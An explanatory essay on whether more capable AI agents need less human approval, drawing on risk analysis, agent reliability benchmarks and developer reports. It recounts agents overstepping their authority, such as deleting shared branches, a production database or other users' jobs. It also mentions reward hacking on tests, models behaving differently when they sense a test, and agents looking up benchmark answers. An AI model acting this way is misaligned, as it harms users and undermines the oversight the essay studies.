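# Does better model capability reduce the need for human supervision of autonomous actions?

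## What does it mean for an AI system to act without human verification?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run code, edit files, operate other software and send messages. A person reads a chatbot's text and decides what to do with it, but with an agent that step is optional. Whoever sets up the agent can require human approval for every action, for certain kinds of action, or for none. Models have become better at the work, and the people who build, use and study agents disagree about how much of that approval is still worth having.

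Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of misbehaviour by its own agents. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a software project. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines and share remote branches on a server. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

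Unlike listing the branches, the delete command was a state change, meaning an action that alters something outside the model, such as a file, database, account or machine. Claude Code treats state changes differently from searches and file reads, which it runs without any check because they cannot modify anything.

An action is reversible if somebody can fully undo its effects within a known time and with a known amount of effort. An edit to a file under version control usually qualifies because the old text is still there. Deleting a shared branch does not reliably qualify. A colleague may have a recent copy and be able to restore the branch, but nobody has confirmed this when the command runs, so the time and effort needed are unknown.

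The blast radius of an action is everything it can affect if it is wrong. A bad change to a local branch can affect one person's machine, while a bad change to a shared branch can affect everyone who works on the project and any automated process that builds software from that branch.

The deletion was also a scope error, an action that serves the task but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager" and gives other examples. When one user said "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to somebody else. Another agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Scope errors are hard to spot because they look like sensible problem-solving.

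An agent acts without human verification whenever it makes a state change that no person examined and allowed beforehand. A user who types "clean up old branches" has authorised a goal but hasn't seen the delete command. A user who switches on automatic approval for a whole session has examined none of the actions in it. A second model that reads the command and lets it through may be a good check, but it isn't human verification.

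In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as action. The agent chooses which procedure to follow, and the user learns which one it chose only by checking.

### Capability, reliability and authorisation

Calling a model "better" can mean that it is more capable, more reliable, or more likely to stay within what the user authorised, and people arguing about supervision tend to conflate the three. Capability is how hard a task the system can complete, and developers usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the system performs under normal variation and faults, and how limited its failures are.

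Suppose three systems are given the branch job. The first is a ten-line script that can only delete local branches whose work has already been merged into the main version of the project. It has almost no capability, but it does the same thing every time and never touches the server. The second is a mediocre agent that asks before it touches the server, but on one run in five it misreads a date and deletes a local branch still in use. It stays within its authority but is unreliable. The third is an excellent agent that correctly identifies every stale branch, local and remote, on every run and deletes them all. It exceeds its authority each time by deleting the remote branches, and making it more accurate at recognising stale branches would not change that.

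*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and treats all four as independent of capability. High capability therefore doesn't guarantee reliability, and a weaker system can be very reliable within its limits. The paper mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both had looked capable in internal assessments.

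Rabanser and colleagues count compliance with constraints as part of reliability, under safety. That works when somebody has written the constraints down. In the branch case, nobody had written "leave the server alone", so an agent could obey every stated rule and still do something the user did not want. A more capable model might well be better at guessing what the user meant, but a higher score on finished tasks does not establish this, so it has to be measured separately.

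### Where a person can step in

Verification is one part of human supervision, which covers approving actions before they happen, watching the agent and interrupting it as it works, and auditing its actions afterwards. These practices differ greatly in what they can still prevent. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, discusses all of them.

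Approval beforehand can prevent the whole loss. It depends on the person understanding what they are approving. A prompt that shows a delete command with a matching pattern in it does not show which branches the pattern will hit, or who uses them. Shavit and colleagues make this the main difficulty with approval, and add that it grows when a user must approve many actions and so approves each one quickly. (Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its prompts, according to Anthropic.)

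Interrupting an agent can prevent only the actions it has not yet taken. A single delete command finishes too quickly to interrupt. If an agent spends an hour moving records from one database to another, a person who notices a fault after five minutes can save most of them. However, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause problems. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations when its user shuts it down. They propose that the agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that would tell those two invitees that the meeting may not take place.

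An audit happens too late to stop the action it reviews. It can lead to a repair if the action was reversible, and it can prevent the next mistake of the same kind. Shavit and colleagues therefore suggest, as a rule of thumb, that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

Audits find errors that nobody would have caught from the result alone. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers gave an agent data on how fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent was supposed to average the speeds for each fly and then average across flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the tolerance and the agent passed. The team found the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had worked. That kind of review takes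 a lot of work. Passi and Singh also describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

People who use agents a lot gradually shift from approving actions to interrupting the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active supervision, which is plausible, although experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks that need more input. Either way, they have given up verification and kept a form of supervision that works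 well for long, reversible jobs but badly for a single irreversible command.

### The two positions

The case for less checking starts with the fact that reviewing a correct action takes time and prevents nothing. The failure rate is the probability that one action, of a stated kind in a stated setting, is wrong. If the failure rate is 1 in 20 and each review takes thirty seconds, a perfect reviewer spends an average of ten minutes for each error caught. At 1 in 2,000, the same reviewer spends nearly seventeen hours per error, and few people would stay alert for that long. Waiting for approval also delays the agent's work.

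Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In a sample of nearly a million actions by Anthropic customers' AI agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits".

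The trend has continued. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in March and 46% in October. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) also reports the October figure. For tasks of four to eight hours, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%, but also OpenAI's warning that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Progress also varied by type of work. In October, the agents handled 79% of the jobs of monitoring training runs on their own, but 25% of the jobs of writing code for the systems that run finished models.

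This evidence doesn't quite show that checking has become unnecessary. People intervene less when there are fewer errors to correct, but also when they look less closely. Claude itself judged both the success rate at Anthropic and the irreversibility of the customers' actions. And 0.8% of a million actions is about 8,000 that nobody could undo. Still, as errors get rarer, finding each one takes more human time.

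The opposing case is that someone still bears the consequences when a more capable agent fails. Passi and Singh accept that better agents will fail less often, but deny that the failures will disappear. They argue that an agent that is nearly always right can be harder to supervise than a poor one, because its users become complacent. When the agent does fail, those users risk becoming what Passi and Singh call "moral crumple zones", people who are likely to be blamed for harm they were poorly placed to prevent.

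Shavit and colleagues give an example of a mistake that several parties could have prevented. A user asks an assistant to buy what is needed for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a better model, the company deploying it could have required approval, the user could have withheld the authority to spend money, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can blame the others, while the user loses the price of the ticket. Shavit and colleagues think some decisions, such as large financial transfers that nobody can reverse, may be too risky to delegate even when the chance of error is small.

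### What "risk" refers to

The two sides are partly talking past each other, since one is counting errors and the other is thinking about what an error does. A definition from engineering holds both. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote at a time of public argument over nuclear reactors. A risk analysis, they proposed, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the complete set of them:

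R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, n

For the branch-cleaning agent the list might begin like this.

| Scenario | Probability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a local branch that its owner still wanted | Fairly low | Minutes spent restoring it |
| Deletes a shared branch of which a colleague has a copy | Lower | An hour's disruption for a team |
| Deletes a shared branch of which nobody has a copy | Very low | Weeks of work gone |

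Kaplan and Garrick object to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, because multiplying makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. They prefer to define risk as probability *and* consequence. Yet Rabanser and colleagues cite them as the source for a safety score that multiplies the two. They leave that score out of their overall reliability average because of a similar concern, that including it would make an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time look fine.

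The list also needs a row for scenarios that nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick added one in response to critics who argued that nobody should build reactors because any analysis of a reactor must be incomplete. They agreed that the analysis must be incomplete but rejected the conclusion, because the list for any alternative would be incomplete too.

Kaplan and Garrick write, "Risk is never zero, but it can be small." This also applies to supervised agents, since a person approving an agent's actions will sometimes approve a bad one. Showing that an unsupervised agent could still fail supports keeping the human check, but it is not enough to settle the question. One has to compare the possible failures, their likelihoods and their consequences with and without supervision, scenario by scenario. A lower failure rate by itself changes only the likelihoods.

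## How can a system that fails less often carry as much risk as before?

If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes per action as the old one, it will still make more mistakes per day once people give it more than ten times as much to do. Working out the total takes two quantities besides the failure rate, p. Exposure, N, is the number of actions the system takes in a period, such as a day. Severity, S, is the average loss caused by one wrong action that takes effect. Assuming that nobody stops any of the wrong actions,

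expected loss per period = N × p × S

N × p is the average number of wrong actions in the period, and multiplying by S converts that number into a loss.

Suppose a company's agent takes 200 actions a day and gets 1 in 1,000 of them wrong, at an average cost of $100 per mistake. It fails once every five days on average, for an expected loss of $20 a day. The next model gets only 1 action in 10,000 wrong, so the company lets it take 5,000 actions a day, and it now fails once every two days on average. The company also moves the agent from internal documents to customer accounts, where the average mistake costs three times as much. The expected loss is now $150 a day, 7.5 times what it was with the worse model.

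| Situation | Actions per day (N) | Failure rate (p) | Expected failures per day | Average cost of a failure (S) | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | $100 | $20 |
| New model, same work | 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | $100 | $2 |
| New model, more work | 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | $100 | $50 |
| New model, more work and higher stakes | 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | $300 | $150 |

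If a new model does the same work as the old one, N and S stay fixed, and a tenfold fall in p cuts expected loss tenfold. People who argue that better models need less checking have this case in mind, and they are right about it. Expected loss rises only if the growth in N times the growth in S exceeds the factor by which p fell. In the example, N times S grew by a factor of 75, while p fell by a factor of 10.

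They could also object that the $150 in losses is spread over 25 times as much work. The loss per action has fallen from 10 cents to 3 cents, and if employees used to take the other 4,800 actions and made mistakes of their own, the company's total losses may even have gone down. This is a good argument for using the new model, and even for reviewing a smaller share of its actions, since the average review can now prevent less loss. But someone still bears the total loss, and some of it falls on customers who get none of the savings.

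Holding S fixed is also harder than it sounds, because S is an average over whichever mistakes remain. Suppose the old model made 100 mistakes a year, of which 90 cost $10 each and 10 cost $1,000 each, for a total of $10,900. On identical work the new model makes five of the cheap mistakes and five of the expensive ones. Its failure rate is ten times lower, but the loss has only about halved, to $5,050, because the improvement mostly removed mistakes that hardly mattered. (It could go the other way if the developer concentrated on the expensive ones.)

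### The chance that anything goes wrong

Someone deciding whether to leave an agent running overnight may care less about the average loss than about the chance of any failure at all. One action goes right with probability 1 − p. If actions fail independently of one another, the chance that all N go right is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, and the chance of some failure is whatever is left:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

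For the old model, this is 18% on any given day. For the new model, it is 2% with the same 200 actions and 39% with 5,000.

The same reasoning covers a single task with n steps, if one wrong step spoils the result:

chance that a task of n steps has no error = (1 − p)^n

An agent that gets 1 step in 100 wrong has a 90% chance of completing 10 steps without an error, but only a 37% chance of completing 100. If the error rate falls to 1 in 1,000, the chance for 100 steps rises to 90%, but the chance for 1,000 steps is only 37%. A tenfold improvement therefore lets the agent take on tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. A user who always assigns the longest task the agent can plausibly manage will see about the same share of tasks fail as before.

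This formula is too pessimistic when the agent can notice and repair a wrong step, as a coding agent can when a test fails. It fits better when a wrong step makes a change that nobody can reverse.

### When every copy has the same flaw

The average number of failures is N × p whether they arrive one at a time or all together, so the expected loss is the same whether or not failures are independent. The two probability formulas assume independence, which is doubtful for AI agents because a company that runs a hundred agents is often running a hundred copies of one model. An input that misleads one copy will tend to mislead the others.

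Two systems that each take 5,000 actions a day can both average one failure per 10,000 actions, or 0.5 a day, and still fail in very different ways. In the first, each action has its own small, independent chance of going wrong, so the system has at least one failure on 39% of days and hardly ever more than four in a day. The second gets everything right except on one day in 10,000, when something unusual happens, such as a supplier changing the date format on its invoices, and all 5,000 actions are wrong. It runs for an average of 27 years before such a day. Those 5,000 mistakes may well do more harm than 5,000 separate ones would, because everybody needs the same repair at the same time.

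A good record is also much weaker evidence about the second system. Independent failures at this rate would almost certainly produce a mistake within two years, but there is a 93% chance that the shared flaw would not appear in that time.

Real systems presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, but copies of a model can behave very much alike. Anthropic found a clear example when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a small group of customers in April 2026. The test gave models a set of crashes from the Firefox web browser and scored how well the models turned the underlying bugs into working attacks. Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, even when the runs started from different categories of crash.

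That shared choice was good for Mythos Preview but may have been bad for a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored *higher* after the testers removed the two bugs. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet could also see that the two bugs looked promising but could not exploit them, and explored the others properly only once those two were gone. If so, the same habit held Sonnet back in repeated runs.

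Training can also give every copy a harmful habit. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of the dangers from Mythos Preview, mentions a model that learns during training to pass software tests by writing in the expected answers, and then does the same whenever a similar situation comes up in real use. The assessment also covers bad behaviour that is rare overall but reliably triggered by some particular context. Anthropic thinks it possible, though unlikely, that the behaviour could do serious damage in such a context. The average failure rate might then be very low, but it would understate the risk to someone whose work involved that context.

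### Does use grow with capability?

The worked example assumes that a company gives a better model more to do. The most direct evidence on whether people do this is Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. The researchers had Claude rate nearly a million actions by customers' agents for risk and autonomy, but they could not link those actions into sessions. They had whole sessions for Claude Code, so they could time each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

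The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over the months of the study, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. If the agent worked at a steady pace, it was taking nearly twice as many steps in a row without human intervention in these turns. Its failure rate per step would have had to fall by almost half to keep the same chance of completing such a turn without a failure.

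The increase was smooth across model releases, however. Anthropic's researchers argue that if capability alone determined how much autonomy people allow, it would have jumped whenever a new model came out. They think it more likely that heavy users were building up trust and trying more ambitious tasks while the product improved. The gradual rise in full automatic approval as users gain experience fits this explanation, although some of the rise may occur because Claude Code asks for approval by default and people take a while to change their settings.

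So the study does not show that a better model causes heavier use. Its finding is in one way worse for the person relying on the agent. A user who has watched 700 sessions go well has learned something about the model, but the failure rate p does not change between releases, so if exposure grows, the expected loss grows too.

Anthropic's researchers draw a more optimistic conclusion. They describe a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could already handle more autonomy than people give them. They cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. By comparison, even the extreme turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The researchers warn that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because METR's measures difficulty in tests where mistakes have no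 consequences, while the 42 minutes is elapsed time. A 50% success rate is also a low bar for work that nobody will check. But if the overhang is real, exposure could grow a good deal before anyone releases another model.

People also tend to be less involved in complex tasks, which have more chances to go wrong. Among customers' agents, human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, and the researchers regard both figures as upper bounds. They suggest that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who approve less.

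Some evidence points the other way. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of Claude Code users was doubling and people were returning from holiday to more tightly defined work. Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This somewhat limits what it does alone, although it may not stop at the right moments.

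Total use has grown. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Better models are clearly part of the reason, but these figures don't show how much of the growth came from them rather than from marketing, price or fashion.

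None of this growth is inevitable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately instead of treating it as a necessary result of capability. Developers therefore have partial control over N and S. A company that upgrades its model and keeps the agent on the same 200 actions a day gets most or all of the tenfold reduction, but it has to choose that limit and give up the extra work the new model could have done.

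### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

Anthropic made this argument about its own model, Mythos Preview, in the system card, a report on testing released with the model. Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developer and users intend. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin and on essentially every dimension it could measure, but believed that it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released.

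Anthropic explains how a system that fails less often can carry as much risk as before by comparing a seasoned mountain guide with a careless novice. Clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs, and the guide can take them to the most remote and dangerous parts. The added danger can outweigh the guide's greater care.

Anthropic gives several reasons to think a model can resemble the guide. When a more capable model acts on a bad intention or a dangerous misunderstanding, it can do greater harm, which increases S. Mythos Preview, for example, was exceptionally strong at breaking into computer systems. A more capable model also tends to use methods that ordinary users find less intuitive, so a casual look at its work is less likely to reveal a problem. And because it usually does well, people have a reason to give it more access and watch it less, which raises exposure and lets more of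 its wrong actions take effect.

All versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had used appeared to pose less risk than earlier models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, on every assessment that isolated the model's own tendencies. The final version took reckless or destructive actions at a uniquely low rate, but those it took tended to have more dramatic consequences. When a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation job on a server, it ended all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful.

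Anthropic had not foreseen how serious such incidents could be when it first let its staff use the early versions. Its automated tests had trouble imitating the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened. The worked example leaves out this complication. A failure rate applies to a particular kind of action in a particular setting, so people who respond to a low p by moving the model to longer and harder work are giving it work for which nobody has measured p.

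However, the claim about Mythos Preview is modest and rests on the developer's own judgement. The *Alignment Risk Update* put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". This rating covers only harmful actions that violate Anthropic's principles for the model or are self-evidently undesirable. It excludes honest mistakes, which may well account for most failures in ordinary use. Nearly all of the few dozen significant incidents involved early versions, and Anthropic changed the training in response. The mountain-guide comparison also supports the opposing argument, because a seasoned guide is safer than a novice on an easy path. Anthropic applied similar reasoning when it urged outside customers not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that was hard to reverse.

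One could also doubt that the system fails less often. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, accepts the argument about responsibility and supervision but points out that a model this capable would be good at looking aligned even if it was not. Anthropic's tests give this worry some support. Measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, it registered that it might be in a test, whether or not it wrote this down. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the measured p is too low.

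Improvement has not been steady in later models. In June 2026 Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment and reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. With Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the new rating does not mean there was a measured rise in the failure rate.

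### What drivers do with safer cars

Road safety researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether people offset safety improvements by taking less care, which they call risk compensation. The argument began with the economist Sam Peltzman, who studied safety features that the American government made compulsory in the 1960s. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and dual braking systems among them. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices, but Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths. His data suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if better-protected people drove less carefully.

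Other researchers disputed the statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that his equations proved unstable when reconstructed, and argues that he left out important factors. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used detailed data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and attributed about 37,000 fewer deaths between 1975 and 1978 to the federal standards. He also found somewhat *fewer* fatal collisions with pedestrians. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the direct benefit of the devices appeared to far outweigh it.

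The best-known experiment used taxis in Munich. Antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, had done very well on test tracks, and an analysis of past crashes had predicted that fitting them to every car in Germany would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without the brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Overall, the two groups crashed about equally often, though in different kinds of accident. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

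Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than Peltzman's, because it rules out the possibility that careful drivers chose the safer cars. But this was one experiment with professional drivers in one city, and findings elsewhere are mixed. The literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a meta-analysis in which cycle helmets reduced injuries with little sign of harmful side effects, but also studies in which some riders went faster with a helmet on. *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK* found that people's behaviour was overall unrelated to their own vaccination but became riskier while vaccination rates in the wider population were rising. If agent users behave similarly, they may supervise less closely because they hear that models in general have improved, whether or not their own agent has become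 more reliable at their work.

The research on cars makes it plausible that people take less care when failures become rarer, but gives little reason to expect that this will usually cancel out the whole benefit. However, a driver with better brakes can compensate only so much. He can drive faster or follow the next car more closely, but he is unlikely to drive 25 times as far, whereas a company can make its agent take 25 times as many actions a day by changing its settings.

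A driver also risks being hurt in his own crashes. A user who lets an agent tidy a shared code repository may lose nothing when it deletes a colleague's branch. Whether or not Peltzman was right about pedestrians, the person who decides how far to trust an agent often has less reason than a driver to be careful, because the agent's mistakes harm someone else.

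## Do more capable models fail less often, and more predictably?

Newer models clearly fail less often than older ones on the same tasks. Somebody deciding whether to stop checking an agent also needs to know how predictable its failures are. If an agent always fails on the same 20% of tasks, its user can do those and hand over the rest. If it could fail on any task, the user has to check everything or accept the failures.

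Most tests cannot distinguish these cases because they run each task once and report the average. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran each task five times on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models' release dates ran from early 2024 to mid-2026, and they ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One set of tasks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

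The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked the record of each run for broken rules.

### The same task, five times

The Princeton team's measure of outcome consistency uses the share of runs that succeed on each task, written p̂ₜ for task t. Over T tasks,

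outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. With five runs, a 4–1 split scores 0.36 and a 3–2 split scores 0.04.

Suppose a steady agent and an erratic one each attempt ten tasks five times. The steady agent always succeeds on six tasks and always fails on the other four. The erratic agent succeeds on three runs out of five on every task. Both are 60% accurate, but the steady agent's consistency is 1 and the erratic agent's is 0.04.

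On the study's public scoreboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the most accurate agent completes 80% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.85. With five runs per task, that score implies that somewhere between 16% and 23% of tasks succeeded on some runs and failed on others, although nothing about the task had changed. Where they could, the researchers had also set the models' temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the output, to zero. Ordinary use may be less consistent. (An early version of the study made the agents look worse than this, because a mistake in the formula gave zero to every task whose runs were not unanimous.)

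Even when an agent reached the same result twice, it often got there differently. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and the cost of a run varied a lot, especially on GAIA. This makes their work harder to audit, since an auditor who understands one run can't assume the next one followed the same plan.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more in which one they use. That may be right, but consistency alone is a poor reason to prefer a smaller model. The least accurate agent on the scoreboard completes only 17% of tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is higher than that of ten of the other fourteen agents, presumably because it consistently fails the same tasks.

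Robustness is each agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. Most agents coped well with broken tools and altered data formats. Rewording the request made more difference, even though the meaning stayed the same ("end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", for example). The four most accurate agents on the scoreboard score between 0.84 and 0.90 for robustness to rewording, so they lost 10% to 16% of their successes. Accuracy fell more on GAIA, perhaps because a slight misreading there can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search, whereas an airline's booking system allows only a few sensible actions.

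### Knowing which tasks will fail

An agent that sometimes fails would still be fairly safe to leave unsupervised if it could tell when it was likely to be wrong and ask a person for help. This requires both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, and discrimination is how well that confidence separates the tasks it got right from the ones it got wrong.

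Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and reports 80% confidence in every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but a person with time to review 20 tasks has to pick them at random and will find four of the 20 failures on average. If the agent had given its 20 failures the lowest confidence, the reviewer could have found all of them in the same time.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, but discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, has not kept up. It has stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than earlier ones. It has generally improved on τ-bench, but from a very low starting level. Most models' stated confidence on the airline tasks still didn't help identify which ones had failed, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. All the agents were also badly overconfident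 on those tasks.

The scoreboard measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent scores 0.54. The agent ranked first for overall reliability completes about 75% of tasks and has a discrimination score of 0.75. If the agent acts alone when confident and otherwise asks a person, this second agent could well be the better choice, even though it is less accurate.

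The researchers asked each model to rate itself because most customers have no other method. Someone with access to a model's internal probabilities, or with enough past results to train a separate predictor, might get better warnings. The τ-bench scores are also rough, since 26 tasks give a good model few chances to fail.

### Broken rules and scope errors

The clearest improvement is in how often agents break rules. On Princeton's scoreboard, the least accurate agent broke at least one rule in a third of its tasks, while the four most accurate did so in 1% to 6% of theirs. The airline rules required the agent to verify a customer's identity, charge and refund the right amounts, and cancel or change only what the customer had requested or confirmed. The last rule covers scope errors, at least where someone has written down the scope. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation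 for every model.

There is weaker evidence that the remaining violations became milder. The researchers weighted each task with a violation by the worst thing that happened in it: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The average weight was 0.60 for the least accurate agent and 0.12, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.53 for the four most accurate, so violations by two of those four were only slightly milder. These averages rest on few cases because violations had become rare, but they suggest that severity, S, need not fall along with the failure rate, p. GPT-4o, which judged the violations, is also much older than the best models in the study and may have missed subtle violations.

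In Anthropic's tests, the final version of Claude Mythos Preview took reckless or destructive actions at a uniquely low rate, which is consistent with the scoreboard. But in September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The same month, The Next Web reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found that GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards switched off, took out-of-scope actions in simulations more often than its predecessor.

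These results can all be correct. An agent on an airline desk has few possible actions and explicit rules about them, and a better model follows those rules more accurately. In a more open setting, a better model can also do things its predecessor could not. The older model may have stayed within its scope partly because it lacked the skill to leave it. If so, its low rate of going beyond that scope was not evidence of restraint.

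### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would need no separate work on reliability, since it would always succeed and could truthfully report 100% confidence every time. But they think this argument for working only on capability has little practical relevance, because current models are far from perfect and researchers replace each set of tasks with a harder one as models catch up.

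The scoreboard supports the objection more than this reply suggests. The four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness but leaves out safety, is 0.69 for the least accurate agent and 0.85 for the most accurate. Between those two agents, the shortfall from a perfect score roughly halves, from 0.31 to 0.15, while the error rate falls by about three quarters, from 83% to 20%. The researchers call the improvement in reliability small, but for the two benchmarks together it might be fairer to call it slower than the improvement in accuracy. On GAIA, however, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

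Agents with similar accuracy can still differ in reliability. Two agents on the scoreboard each complete about 50% of tasks, but one has an outcome consistency of 0.55 and keeps 96% of its successes when somebody rewords the request, while the other scores 0.67 and keeps 87%. A company choosing between them would need to know whether its customers phrase requests unpredictably.

The reply about ever harder tasks also assumes that people give better models harder work. If an airline used its agent only for simple cancellations, better models might get close enough to perfect at that job for the objection to hold.

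The study has other limits. The researchers used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and ran each with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. They did not test products such as Claude Code. They also found that some agents had looked up GAIA's answers on websites that hosted copies, and that the answers were in a file the agents could open. They closed both loopholes before producing the final results.

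### How long can a task be?

The Princeton tests provide little information about how reliability changes with the length of a task, which matters to someone who wants to leave an agent running all afternoon. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

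*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. It included too few tasks to measure horizons at success rates such as 95% with any confidence. Few people would let an agent make irreversible changes unchecked if it failed one time in five, so the horizons that matter most for supervision are those at higher success rates, which nobody has measured.

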